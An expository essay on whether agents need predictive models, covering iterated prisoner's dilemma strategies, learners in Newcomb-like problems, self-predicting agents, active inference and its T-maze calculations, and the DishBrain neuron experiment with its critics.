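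An opponent who knows the agent's algorithm can also use it against the agent. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, gives each action a probability that depends on how well it has done. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary who repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to its probability. Any action EXP3 starts to favour then brings a higher loss, so the algorithm drifts towards giving every action the same probability. With three actions, it then loses about 1/3 per round, although sticking to any one action would eventually have reduced the loss to almost nothing per round.

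### When a longer memory brings no advantage

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that when two players repeat the same game indefinitely, the one with the longer memory does not necessarily have an advantage. Their main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. According to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, the usual payoffs are 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

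If Ann bases each move only on the last round, Bob can earn as much on average by remembering only that round as by remembering the whole match. Suppose Bob does remember the whole match, and record how often, in the long run, he cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Now replace him with a player who remembers only the last round and cooperates after each outcome with the recorded probability. Because Ann's choices also depend only on the last round, the four outcomes occur as often as before, and both players earn the same on average.

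Press and Dyson also found that a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs by using a simple rule based on the previous round, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. The table gives one such rule for Ann. The last column shows her probability of cooperating next, minus 1 if she has just cooperated.

| Last round | Probability that Ann cooperates next | Change in her cooperation |
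|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Over a long match, Ann's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these changes must average zero. If x is Ann's payoff in a round and y is Bob's, each change is equal to

[(x − 1) − 3(y − 1)] / 26.

For example, when both cooperate, this gives (2 − 6)/26 = −4/26. Since the average is zero, Ann's average payoff must exceed 1 by three times as much as Bob's does, whatever Bob does. If he always cooperates, he earns 1.91 and she earns 3.73. If he always defects, both earn 1.

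Ann doesn't predict anything; she needs only four probabilities and a source of randomness. Someone had to do the algebra to find her rule, but she can follow it without understanding it. Bob can't change the relationship by modelling her, although a model would show him that cooperating is his best response. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that an agent always needs a predictive model when its opponent reacts.

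Her rule does badly when both players use it, because each one's gain above 1 must then be three times the other's, which is possible only if both earn exactly 1. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, strategies like hers don't take over evolving populations. *The Art of War* describes them as generally unstable, but says they can be effective if a player can identify opponents and adjust to their type. This gives her a reason to remember whom she is facing.

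The result about memory also assumes that Bob already has the right short-memory rule. If he doesn't know Ann's four probabilities, he has to estimate them from many rounds, and if she changes them, he has to notice. So finding a good strategy may take a lot of memory even if using it takes little. Memory can also affect how a population develops. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* extends the analysis to larger groups and longer memories and reaches the conclusion in its title.

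### Payoffs that depend on the policy

Trial and error can go wrong in a different way when an opponent responds to the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate what each action earns and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a player who almost always takes one box earns about 10 when she does so and about 15 when she takes both. She therefore starts taking both more often, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty more often in response, until taking both earns 5 and taking one earns nothing. She settles on taking both, although always taking one box would have earned 10.

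In decision theory, a policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates for all actions become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

Some learners never settle. In the problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts a man's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find him. If the man stays in Damascus with probability p and survival is worth 10, his average payoff is

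p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1/2, so he should toss a coin. A learner that nearly always takes the action that currently looks best can't do this, because whichever city it favours becomes the more dangerous one. Learners that shift gradually towards better actions can settle on the coin toss, and some also learn to play rock-paper-scissors at random against an opponent who knows their policy.

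Random play stops being safe if a loss scores −10 and the opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as the player. Two players who choose at random each average (1 − 10)/3 = −3 per round. If the player always picks rock, so does the opponent, and every round is a draw. But a learner will then find that paper wins, so it switches to paper and the opponent follows. Bell and colleagues found in experiments that learners kept switching moves, at longer and longer intervals. They suspect that these learners never settle but haven't proved it.

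A better model of what each action does under the current policy wouldn't solve the problem in Newcomb's case, because it would also predict that taking both boxes earns 5 more. The player has to compare whole policies. If the game repeats and the predictor adjusts to her current policy, she can do this by trial and error. She could take one box for 100 games, take both for the next 100, and compare the averages of 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies in this way find the best of those they consider. For a company choosing how its self-driving cars should behave, such trials would be slow, because other drivers might take months to adjust, so the company would have more reason to predict their response.

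### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that predicts others may also have to predict itself, because those others are forming expectations about it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that because other learners keep changing, agents should prepare for a predicted future instead of repeating what worked in the past. But if Ann predicts Bob while Bob predicts Ann, each prediction depends on the other. Methods that account for a partner's learning often assume that the partner isn't doing the same.

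Meulemans and colleagues give the agent beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes both the agent and its environment, whereas most theories treat an agent's policy as separate from the world it predicts. Each universe predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations. After each step, the agent raises the probability of the universes that predicted correctly and lowers that of the others, then uses these predictions to plan. Because the same beliefs cover the agent and its environment, the agent's own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

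This affects how it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose an agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability q. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q). Cooperation is better when

3q > 5 − 4q,

which means that q must be above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will always defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability c, defecting earns 1 + c more than cooperating. So two identical agents that recognise their similarity can earn 3 each, while two that ignore it earn 1 each.

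Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way. Evidential decision theorists hold that it should, while causal decision theorists hold that only the effects of the choice count. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict.

Their main convergence result requires a "grain of truth", meaning the agent must assign the real universe some probability from the start. Its predictions then approach the truth, even if the other agents keep learning. The agents eventually come arbitrarily close to a state where each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never tries, so the outcome may not be the best available.

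A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the real universe contains other agents as complicated as the one predicting them. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that lets agents reason consistently about others that use the same device. Their ideal agent considers every computable universe and gives simpler ones more probability. A universe that contains similar agents has a shorter description than one that contains unrelated agents, so the agent expects others to be somewhat similar to itself.

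The work shows that agents can model one another without an endless regress, and that this can make new forms of cooperation possible. It is less informative about whether agents need such models, because its agents are idealised and have prediction built in from the start. The argument that past experience goes out of date also applies to weather whose patterns change by themselves. Even an ideal predictor couldn't escape the payoff relationship that Ann enforces with her four probabilities. If it cared only about its own average payoff and Ann never changed her rule, it would do best by always cooperating, and she would earn nearly twice as much as it did.

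## How active inference describes an agent

Meulemans and colleagues build prediction into their ideal agents so that the agents can cope with other learners, but active inference assumes that every agent has a predictive model, even one alone in an unchanging environment. How far this conflicts with the optionality thesis depends on whether the agent contains the model or an observer merely uses it to describe the agent. The literature contains both views, partly because it combines the free energy principle, which describes anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings, with active inference, a theory of how agents choose what to do.

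### Things with boundaries

The neuroscientist Karl Friston is the main author of both active inference and the free energy principle. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explains that the principle starts from the assumption that a thing exists and describes what it must then do, whereas many biological theories describe what things must do in order to exist. The paper calls the principle almost a tautology and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which isn't enough on its own to work out how to throw a ball. To get a testable theory, a researcher has to commit to a particular model of a particular system.

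In this framework, a thing is whatever has a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the thing, and active states, through which the thing affects its surroundings. If μ stands for the states inside, η for the states outside and b for the blanket, the condition is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

In other words, for someone who knows the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside.

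The blanket of the woman who bets on the weather from a windowless office consists of the sensor's reports and her bets. The condition fails if b includes only today's report and bet, because her memory of earlier reports is further evidence about the weather. If b includes the whole history of reports and bets, the condition holds, because everything she knows about the day's weather came from the reports. Friston and colleagues define things both by their momentary states and by their whole paths through time, and hold that the two definitions lead to the same notion. But describing an agent with a useful memory seems to require the definition based on paths.

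*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) says that the internal states of anything with a Markov blanket will look as if they track what is outside. A model of this kind is compatible with the optionality thesis, as are the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues ascribe to a doorstop.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov defends both the principle and active inference, but argues that the principle is not a theory of agency because it covers only beliefs about the present. Active inference adds two assumptions. The agent has beliefs about the future, including what it would prefer to observe, and it chooses actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. Leventov therefore thinks the principle inspired active inference but does not imply it.

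Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, claim to derive this way of choosing from physics. They consider agents whose behaviour follows with certainty from a detailed enough description of outside events. Let s be the future course of those events and a the agent's future actions, with all probabilities taking account of what has happened so far. If s determines a, then for every s that leads to a,

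P(s | a) = P(s) / P(a), and so −ln P(a) = ln P(s | a) − ln P(s).

The average of the right-hand side over the courses of events that go with action a is what Da Costa and colleagues call expected free energy, so the most likely actions are those with the lowest expected free energy. The derivation is valid, but it applies equally to a weathervane, whose direction depends on the wind. They interpret P(s) as the agent's preferences, although in the equation it is only the probability of what will happen. On this interpretation, a weathervane in a place with mostly westerly winds would prefer westerly winds. Leventov therefore seems right that a theory of choice needs a further assumption.

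### The generative model

An active-inference agent uses a generative model, which gives the probabilities that connect hidden states, actions and observations. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, build it from three parts:

- p(s₁), the probability of each hidden state at the start
- p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the probability of each state at step t, given the previous state and action
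- p(oₜ | sₜ), the probability of each observation, given the present state.

Multiplying these together over all the steps gives the probability of any series of states and observations under any series of actions.

The standard example is a T-maze. An animal starts at the junction of two arms, and food lies in the left or right arm with equal odds. A cue at the foot of the maze indicates the arm with the food 90% of the time. The animal has two moves and must stay in any arm it enters. The food never moves, and there are no other actors. In the animal's model, p(s₁) gives each arm a probability of 1/2 of containing the food, the transitions change the animal's position but not the food's, and the cue is right with probability 0.9.

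When the animal makes an observation, it revises its belief q(s) about the hidden state by minimising the variational free energy,

F = Σₛ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

where p(o, s) is the probability that the model gives to the observation and the state together. An equivalent form is

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p), which measures how much the distribution q differs from p and is zero only when they are the same. The last term is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model.

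If the cue indicates left and the animal still considers both arms equally likely, F is 1.20. If it raises its belief in "left" to 0.9, F falls to 0.69, its lowest possible value, which equals the surprise of an observation that had a probability of one half. The belief that minimises F is the one that Bayes' rule gives, as in the weather example. Minimising F is useful when an exact calculation would take too long, because the agent can search for the best belief within a simpler class.

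An agent can also make its predictions and observations agree by changing what it observes. Steven Byrnes gives the example of a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. On the active-inference account, the lizard implicitly predicts a constant body temperature and acts to make that prediction true. Byrnes thinks this account adds confusion for no benefit, since one can instead describe the lizard as seeking a reward. Leventov replies that neither description is inherently more normal than the other, and that researchers should find out which better predicts the lizard's behaviour.

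### Risk, ambiguity and information

F scores beliefs after an observation has arrived. To choose an action, the agent also needs a score for future observations. Writers on active inference usually call a sequence of future actions a "policy", but I use "plan" because a policy in the ordinary sense can respond to new observations. Let π be a plan, and let q(s | π) and q(o | π) be the agent's predicted distributions over states and observations if it follows π. The agent's preferences are another distribution, p_C(o), which is high for observations it wants. Its logarithm, log p_C(o), serves as the utility of o.

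The expected free energy of a plan is

G(π) = D[q(o | π) ‖ p_C(o)] + Σₛ q(s | π) H[p(o | s)].

The divergence, called the risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The sum, called the ambiguity, uses the entropy H to measure how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the state.

The same quantity also splits into pragmatic and epistemic value:

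G(π) = −E[log p_C(o)] − E[D[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)]],

where E is the average over the predicted observations. Pragmatic value, E[log p_C(o)], is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. Epistemic value is how much it expects the observations to change its beliefs. Both have a minus sign because a good plan has a low G. The two versions agree because the information that observations carry about states equals the entropy of the observations minus the ambiguity.

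In the T-maze, the cue carries

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

of information about the food. Suppose that p_C is 0.6 for finding food, 0.02 for finding an empty arm and 0.19 for each of the cue's two readings. The table scores the first move alone, in bits.

| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cue | 1.40 | 0.47 | −2.40 | 0.53 | 1.87 |
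| Enter an arm | 2.19 | 0 | −3.19 | 1.00 | 2.19 |

Entering an arm is more informative than reading the cue, because an animal that enters an arm learns for certain where the food is. But the animal has a 50% chance of choosing the empty arm, so reading the cue has the lower score.

This result depends on the preferences. If p_C were 0.1 for an empty arm and 0.15 for each reading of the cue, the scores would be 2.21 for the cue and 1.03 for an arm, and the animal would go straight into an arm. If it instead scored both moves together and allowed for what it would learn on the way, it would read the cue first, because the total would be 2.73 for reading the cue and following it and 3.06 for entering an arm and staying there.

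An animal that chooses an arm at once finds the food 50% of the time, while one that first reads the cue and follows it finds the food 90% of the time. No fixed sequence of moves can match this, because the right second move depends on what the animal saw. "Cue, then left", for example, succeeds only half the time. A planner that scores fixed sequences therefore has to plan again after looking. The agent that van Oostrum and colleagues describe plans again at every step. It draws a plan at random, with probability proportional to e^(−G), carries out the first action and discards the rest.

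In their own T-maze, the cue is always right, but the agent has only mild preferences. Its first move is to visit the cue with a probability of 30%, to enter each arm with 27%, and to stay in the centre with 15%, so it goes straight into an arm more often than it reads the cue. The most likely single plan is to visit the cue twice, although the second visit would reveal nothing new. The calculation counts the same information twice because it does not update the agent's beliefs on observations the agent has only imagined.

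A method called sophisticated inference does update beliefs in this way, by branching on each observation that might occur. *Validating Sophisticated Inference (SI) Planning Algorithm using the T-Maze Task*, a tutorial for the active-inference software library pymdp, compares the two methods with stronger preferences and a cue that is right 95% of the time. The standard planner assigned a probability of 81% to reading the cue first, while sophisticated inference assigned 98%. Both agents always took the most probable first action, so both read the cue and then found the reward.

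Other theories of choice are special cases of active inference. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), an agent that maximises only epistemic value behaves like a statistician designing the most informative experiment, while pragmatic value corresponds to reward or utility. Active inference weighs the two on a single scale, so the agent doesn't need a separate bonus for curiosity, but someone still has to supply its preferences and model.

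### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues use the generative model to divide behaviour into three kinds. In reactive behaviour, the agent responds to stimuli without anticipating what it will sense as a result. This sense of "reactive" is unrelated to reactive actors, who may plan far ahead. In sentient behaviour, the agent relies on predictions of what it will observe if it takes different actions. In intentional behaviour, it also aims at a particular end state, possibly many steps away. Friston and colleagues use "sentient" as a technical term and leave open whether it has anything to do with subjective experience.

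A thermostat is reactive by this standard. Friston and colleagues also class model-free reinforcement learning as reactive. In Q-learning, for example, an agent keeps a table of learned values for every action in every state and takes the action with the highest value, without predicting what will follow. Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might be sentient but not intentional, and that mammals might be intentional.

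The division depends on how an agent produces its behaviour, so a look-up table that copied a planner's every move would still be reactive. Da Costa and colleagues add that any reinforcement learner that meets their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some implicit model. An observer could therefore describe such a learner as having a model even though its mechanism is reactive.

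Intentional agents use a method that Friston and colleagues call inductive planning. The agent works backward from the state it intends to reach, listing every state from which one action could lead there, then every state from which one action could lead to those, until the list includes its present state. It gives a large penalty to any action that would take it off this route and chooses among the rest by their expected free energy. The agent needs precise knowledge of which states can follow which, but each step requires only simple logical operations.

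They tested this in three simulated environments, none of which contained a reactive actor:

- **Pong.** The agent moved a paddle to keep a ball in play and received random input whenever it missed. In a 5 × 6 box, an agent without an intended state began to produce rallies of up to seven hits after about a minute of simulated time. In a wider, lower box of 8 × 4, its rallies never exceeded four hits. An agent that intended to hit the ball played fluently in the harder game after about three minutes.
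- **A maze.** The agent could see only whether its own square was allowed. It explored for 256 steps, guided by the information it expected to gain, and could then follow a route of about 20 steps to a target.
- **A version of the Tower of Hanoi.** The agent had to rearrange four balls on three towers, which allow 360 arrangements. Each agent attempted 100 problems with up to 12 moves for each. The agent without an intended state failed whenever a problem needed five or more moves, while the one with an intended state solved them all.

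In the easier game, the Pong agent was never told to hit the ball. It learned that missing led to unpredictable input, which made the states where it missed highly ambiguous, so it avoided them. Friston and colleagues had given it part of its world model, a fixed cycle of 40 hidden states and a separate set of states that it could control, and it learned only how these corresponded to what it observed.

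In the Tower of Hanoi, both agents scored their actions only one step ahead, but the intentional agent could also work backwards through as many as 64 moves. The comparison is good evidence that planning further ahead helps in a puzzle with fixed rules. It is weaker evidence that intentions themselves add something separate, because the other agent could not plan as far ahead.

### Neurons that played Pong

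The simulation imitated DishBrain, a real experiment in which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture, and the place and rate of stimulation encoded the ball's position. Activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

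Nobody knows what a dish of neurons would find rewarding, so the researchers relied on a prediction from the free energy principle that the cells would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular signal. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

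The main comparison covered 399 sessions, of which 101 used mouse cells and 138 used human cells. The rest were controls: chips that held only growth medium, living cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information about the game, and simulations in which random noise moved the paddle. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the following 15. Only the cultures that received information about the game had longer rallies in the later period, when they also did better than all the controls. The human cells started out playing worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start.

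A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group received the usual signals. For another, a miss led to a period of silence before the game restarted. For the third, the ball bounced after a miss and play continued. Only the group with the usual signals improved, so information about the ball's position was not enough by itself to produce improvement.

The results after silence fit the theory less well. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the cells' activity, adjusted for the number of spikes, to estimate surprise. This entropy was higher after silence than after unpredictable stimulation, although the cultures learned less from silence. They caution that entropy inside a culture doesn't correspond directly to the unpredictability of its input.

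In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty neuroscientists objected to the DishBrain paper's central claim. The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. They had originally defined it as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A circuit that learns a better reflex could meet that definition but would not meet the 2023 one, which requires predictions of what different actions would lead to.

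Critics also question how much the cells learned. A commenter on Leventov's essay points out that the average rally was only about one hit, even though the paddle seemed to cover nearly half the screen. The differences between the groups are statistically strong, but they are better evidence that something changed than that the cultures played well.

Even if the learning was real, it may not have involved a model. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' blog, describes the cells as firing at random, with predictable stimulation reinforcing the firing that happened to be in the right direction. Leventov argues that active inference is the most practical way to interpret the experiment, but concedes that a form of reinforcement learning would be indistinguishable from it at this scale. Friston and colleagues reject the reinforcement account because nobody gave the cells a reward. However, a critic can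 treat the predictable stimulation as a reward without knowing in advance that the cells would respond to it as one.

Evidence of anticipation would help decide between these accounts. Kagan and colleagues note that in one representative video, the paddle often moves towards where the ball will return before it has reached the far wall. This suggests anticipation, but a learned link between a pattern of stimulation and a movement could have the same effect. The cultures' behaviour is also compatible with their having a generative model, since the simulated agent with such a model produced short rallies too. Friston and colleagues conclude that the cultures may have been sentient but not intentional, because they never sustained play as the simulated agent with an intended state did.

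## How active-inference theorists answer the reduction to search

Nobody has directly answered the argument that only search remains when the environment does not respond, because the argument is a reconstruction. Active-inference theorists have made four arguments for other purposes that would count against it. They hold that search is a special case of inference with a model, that information has value even in an unresponsive environment, that anything that persists must learn about its environment, and that no environment is completely unresponsive.

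### Search as a special case of inference

An active-inference agent prefers plans with low expected free energy, G(π), which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. The tourist who drives from Arad to Bucharest faces neither chance nor ambiguity. Each of her plans leads to one certain observation, o(π), so the score reduces to

G(π) = −log p_C(o(π)),

where p_C again represents her preferences. The plan with the lowest score is the one with the best outcome, so minimising expected free energy here is just searching for the best plan.

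If chance affects the outcome but there is still no ambiguity, the score is

G(π) = −E[log p_C(o)] − H[q(o | π)].

The first term favours preferred outcomes, and the entropy term favours plans with more varied outcomes. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov draws on work by Barp and others to equate the case without ambiguity with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for variety to ordinary rewards. He considers active inference more general because it includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case, but not vice versa.

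Strong preferences also turn an active-inference agent into a reward maximiser. Suppose the player with two slot machines, where A pays with probability 0.6 and B is equally likely to pay every time or never, has only one pull left. Let β be the strength of her preference for a payout, measured in bits:

β = log₂ p_C(payout) − log₂ p_C(no payout).

If we ignore a constant shared by both machines, A is worth 0.6β to her and B is worth 0.5β + 1. The 1 is the bit of information she gains, because one pull reveals which kind of machine B is. She therefore chooses B if β is below 10, even though she will never use what she learns. If β is above 10, she chooses A, as a reward maximiser would. The information gained can never exceed the logarithm of the number of hidden states, so strong enough preferences always outweigh it unless the expected rewards are equal.

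With several moves to plan, the comparison depends on which version of active inference the agent uses. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, cite a proof by Da Costa and others that the standard version, which scores fixed sequences of actions, doesn't guarantee the most reward when it plans more than one step ahead. Sophisticated inference removes this problem by searching a tree of possible beliefs:

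1. The agent considers each action it could take now.
2. For each action, it considers the observations that might follow and works out what it would then believe.
3. It repeats the process from each of those beliefs, down to a fixed depth.
4. It scores an action by the immediate expected free energy plus the average score of what would come next.

With five possible actions per step, the tree contains nearly two million sequences of nine actions, even before the agent allows for different observations. The algorithm therefore drops branches that are unlikely or that score much worse than others. It can then miss something valuable further down a dropped branch, so its guarantee of the most reward is only approximate in practice.

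Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, also plan by search. Their agent first learns a model from scratch from its observations. It then rules out moves into costly states and works backwards from its goals to find the shortest remaining route to any of them.

Active-inference theorists can therefore accept the search thesis for planning, but they reject the further premise that search needs no model, because the branches of the search tree are predictions. However, this reply applies only to search in a model, not to search in the world. The lock machine's counter searches without predicting anything. A theorist can describe it as eliminating hypotheses, but an observer could ascribe a model to a doorstop in the same way, so the description doesn't show that the counter has one.

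Byrnes also doubts that one equation for perception and action tells us how an agent works. If a lizard predicts a temperature of 30 degrees and feels 27, it learns how far off its prediction was. But if it goes left and stays cold, it doesn't learn what would have happened on the right. Byrnes concludes that correcting predictions and choosing actions require different algorithms. Leventov replies that perception exists to guide action and that studying the two as one system is useful, but he accepts that brains and machines almost always implement them separately. The equation is thus compatible with an agent that has a separate search procedure or one that has learned good responses by trial and error.

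### What information is worth when nothing reacts

The cue in the T-maze is valuable even though nothing there reacts to the animal, which shows that an agent can still have something to find out in an unresponsive environment. But the example doesn't distinguish active inference from ordinary planning. A planner that cares only about food also reads the cue, because the cue helps it find the food.

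The two theories differ over whether information has value when the agent can't use it. Let b(s) be the agent's belief in state s, b_o(s) its belief after observation o, and r(s) the payoff in state s. Averaging over the possible observations gives

Σₒ P(o) Σₛ b_o(s) r(s) = Σₛ b(s) r(s).

So an observation raises an ordinary planner's expected payoff only if it could change a later choice. Active inference also counts epistemic value, which is positive whenever an observation is informative, even if no later choice depends on it. That is why the player with one pull left might choose machine B.

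Friston and colleagues argue that methods that maximise the value of states fall short because an agent's objective should depend on its beliefs about states. But an ordinary planner can treat its own beliefs as states and plan how they will change. Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning does this for beliefs about how the environment works. The two sides still disagree about whether a more certain belief should count as an advantage in itself.

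Da Costa and colleagues observe that researchers have long added rules for exploration to agents that seek reward. Hodson and colleagues tested whether active inference's built-in bonus for information helps. Their simulated forager lived on a 10 × 10 grid and could go at most 22 steps without food, 20 without water and 25 without sleep. The locations of all three depended on a hidden season, which had a 5% chance of advancing to the next at each step. From a hill in the middle of the grid, the forager could see the season but not the resources. Its actions did not affect the seasons, and there were no other actors.

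The forager could learn even from an empty square. If it had seen from the hill that it was winter and then walked two steps to a square that had food in winter, there was a 90% chance (0.95²) that it was still winter. If it found no food there, it could infer that the season had changed.

The researchers compared four methods. Each agent knew how the seasons changed but had to learn where the resources were in each season. It kept what it learned from one trial to the next, and a trial ended when the agent exceeded a limit or after 100 steps. All four methods searched the same kind of tree to a depth of nine steps, so they differed mainly in how they valued and simulated what the agent would learn. Sophisticated learning extends sophisticated inference by predicting how future observations would improve the agent's model, including its interpretation of earlier observations. The fourth method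 added a bonus to Bayes-adaptive learning for visiting places the agent had rarely tried. The table shows average survival in steps.

| Method | By the end of the first 20 trials | At trial 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive learning | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive learning with a visiting bonus | 24.9 | 27.6 |

At trial 40, sophisticated learning survived 8% longer than sophisticated inference and 35% longer than Bayes-adaptive learning. It often went to the hill after finding food, because knowing the current season helped it predict when food would return to that place. The visiting bonus made Bayes-adaptive learning worse because it treated the hill like any other rarely visited square, although the hill was much more informative.

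Limited search depth may explain much of the advantage. A Bayes-adaptive planner with unlimited lookahead would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile, given its initial beliefs. A planner that looks only nine steps ahead doesn't account for how knowledge might help it 30 steps later or in the next trial. A bonus for information can make up for this even if information has no value in itself.

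When Hodson and colleagues gave the agents a complete and correct model, Bayes-adaptive learning, which then amounts to ordinary Bayesian reinforcement learning, outperformed sophisticated inference. They think this was probably because sophisticated inference kept going to the hill for information it didn't need. So the information bonus helped while the agent was learning but hurt performance afterwards. They also designed the grid to test the expected strengths of sophisticated learning, so it might do less well in other environments.

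Their agent also sometimes learned the wrong location for a resource early on and kept acting on that belief, so it did not survive long enough to correct the mistake. They expect other Bayesian learners to be vulnerable to the same problem.

In one variation, the forager could survive for 30 steps without a resource. All the agents then began by guessing the season instead of going to the hill, because a wrong guess was unlikely to kill them. As with the combination locks, the value of information depends on how serious the consequences of failed attempts are.

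Comparisons on other tasks found smaller differences. According to Hodson and colleagues, active inference has generally performed about as well as other methods on standard machine-learning tests. They also describe a 2025 study of people choosing among three slot machines. Active inference and reinforcement learning predicted the choices about equally accurately, although a formal comparison favoured active inference.

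All the methods on the seasonal grid used a model, so these results do not show what an agent without one would have done. They are better evidence about how to search than about whether a model is optional.

### Whether everything that persists has to learn

owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, asks what makes something an agent. One commenter on the essay answers that an agent is first of all a persistent boundary, and that anything which maintains such a boundary must be able to observe and learn about its environment. When another commenter asked for a proof, the first gave an informal argument:

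1. The environment varies. It may be warmer or colder, or contain more or less sugar.
2. The agent can survive only in some conditions.
3. It therefore has to observe its surroundings and act to stay in those conditions.
4. There is a delay between observing something and needing to act on it, so the agent must at least behave as if it were making inferences.
5. The environment keeps changing, so an agent that doesn't update its model will eventually steer wrongly and die.

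The commenter who asked for a proof had already searched for one and found a single section of a paper by Friston, with an example that did not obviously generalise. Hundreds of later citations led back to it. The defender pointed to two technical papers on the free energy principle and found the informal argument convincing even without a proof. But the principle is almost a tautology, so a claim about learning needs further assumptions about the system and its environment.

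Rocks are an obvious difficulty because, as *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out, they keep their boundaries longer than living things do but are poor candidates for agents. Defenders reply that a rock has a boundary but no interior in the relevant sense. If someone pushes its surface, the whole rock moves and pushes back as one, so it is "all blanket". A living thing has both internal states and a lasting boundary, whereas a gas has plenty of internal states but no lasting boundary.

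Another commenter objects that one can draw a boundary around a rock's surface and treat everything inside as its interior. The centre of a large rock can stay warm for hours after its surface has cooled, which supports this objection. A different commenter, in a discussion of Byrnes's criticisms, accepts that rocks have something like beliefs and treats a rock's temperature as an inference about the temperature outside. If that counts as learning, then everything that persists learns, but the claim no longer distinguishes agents from anything else that persists.

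Byrnes offers a more direct counterexample, an imagined species of bacterium that lives in an extremely uniform and stable environment. It will eventually evolve to have no machinery for observing or learning about its surroundings. It will still reproduce and regulate its own chemistry, so it would be odd to say that active inference doesn't apply to it. Byrnes admits that a perfectly uniform environment is unrealistic, but the example only has to be possible to refute a claim about everything that persists.

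Suppose a sensor uses 1% of a bacterium's energy, and a bacterium without one loses 50% of its energy whenever conditions change. The sensor is worth having only if conditions change in more than one generation in 50. If they never change, natural selection favours bacteria without the sensor, so the machinery would disappear.

The bacterium shows how much the informal argument's conclusion depends on its first premise, that the environment varies. The bacterium violates that premise, so it doesn't refute the argument as stated. The variation can come entirely from weather or chemistry, so this part of the argument counts against the reactivity thesis. But an agent may not need to learn just because its environment varies. A thermostat copes with changing weather by following a fixed rule. The fourth premise requires only that the agent behave as if it were making inferences, and an observer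 may be able to describe it that way without finding a predictive model inside it.

The defender also accepts that systems which people build and maintain need not follow the free energy principle. A computer program, for example, can last because engineers keep repairing it. The defender prefers to call such systems powerful tools and to reserve the word "agent" for things that maintain themselves. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it excludes many of the cases that interest a supporter of the optionality thesis, such as the lock machine and the chess program. It also leaves open whether a chess program needs a model.

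### Whether the environment always responds

In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Leventov argues that if a system counts as an agent, its environment does too, because the condition that defines a Markov blanket stays the same if the inside and the outside trade places. The system senses the environment's actions, and the environment "senses" the system's. On this view, each side behaves on average as if it were modelling the other. Leventov quotes the biologists Chris Fields and Michael Levin, who consider fully passive training an unrealistic model of any system that interacts physically with a real environment. If they are right, the optionality thesis does not apply to any real environment.

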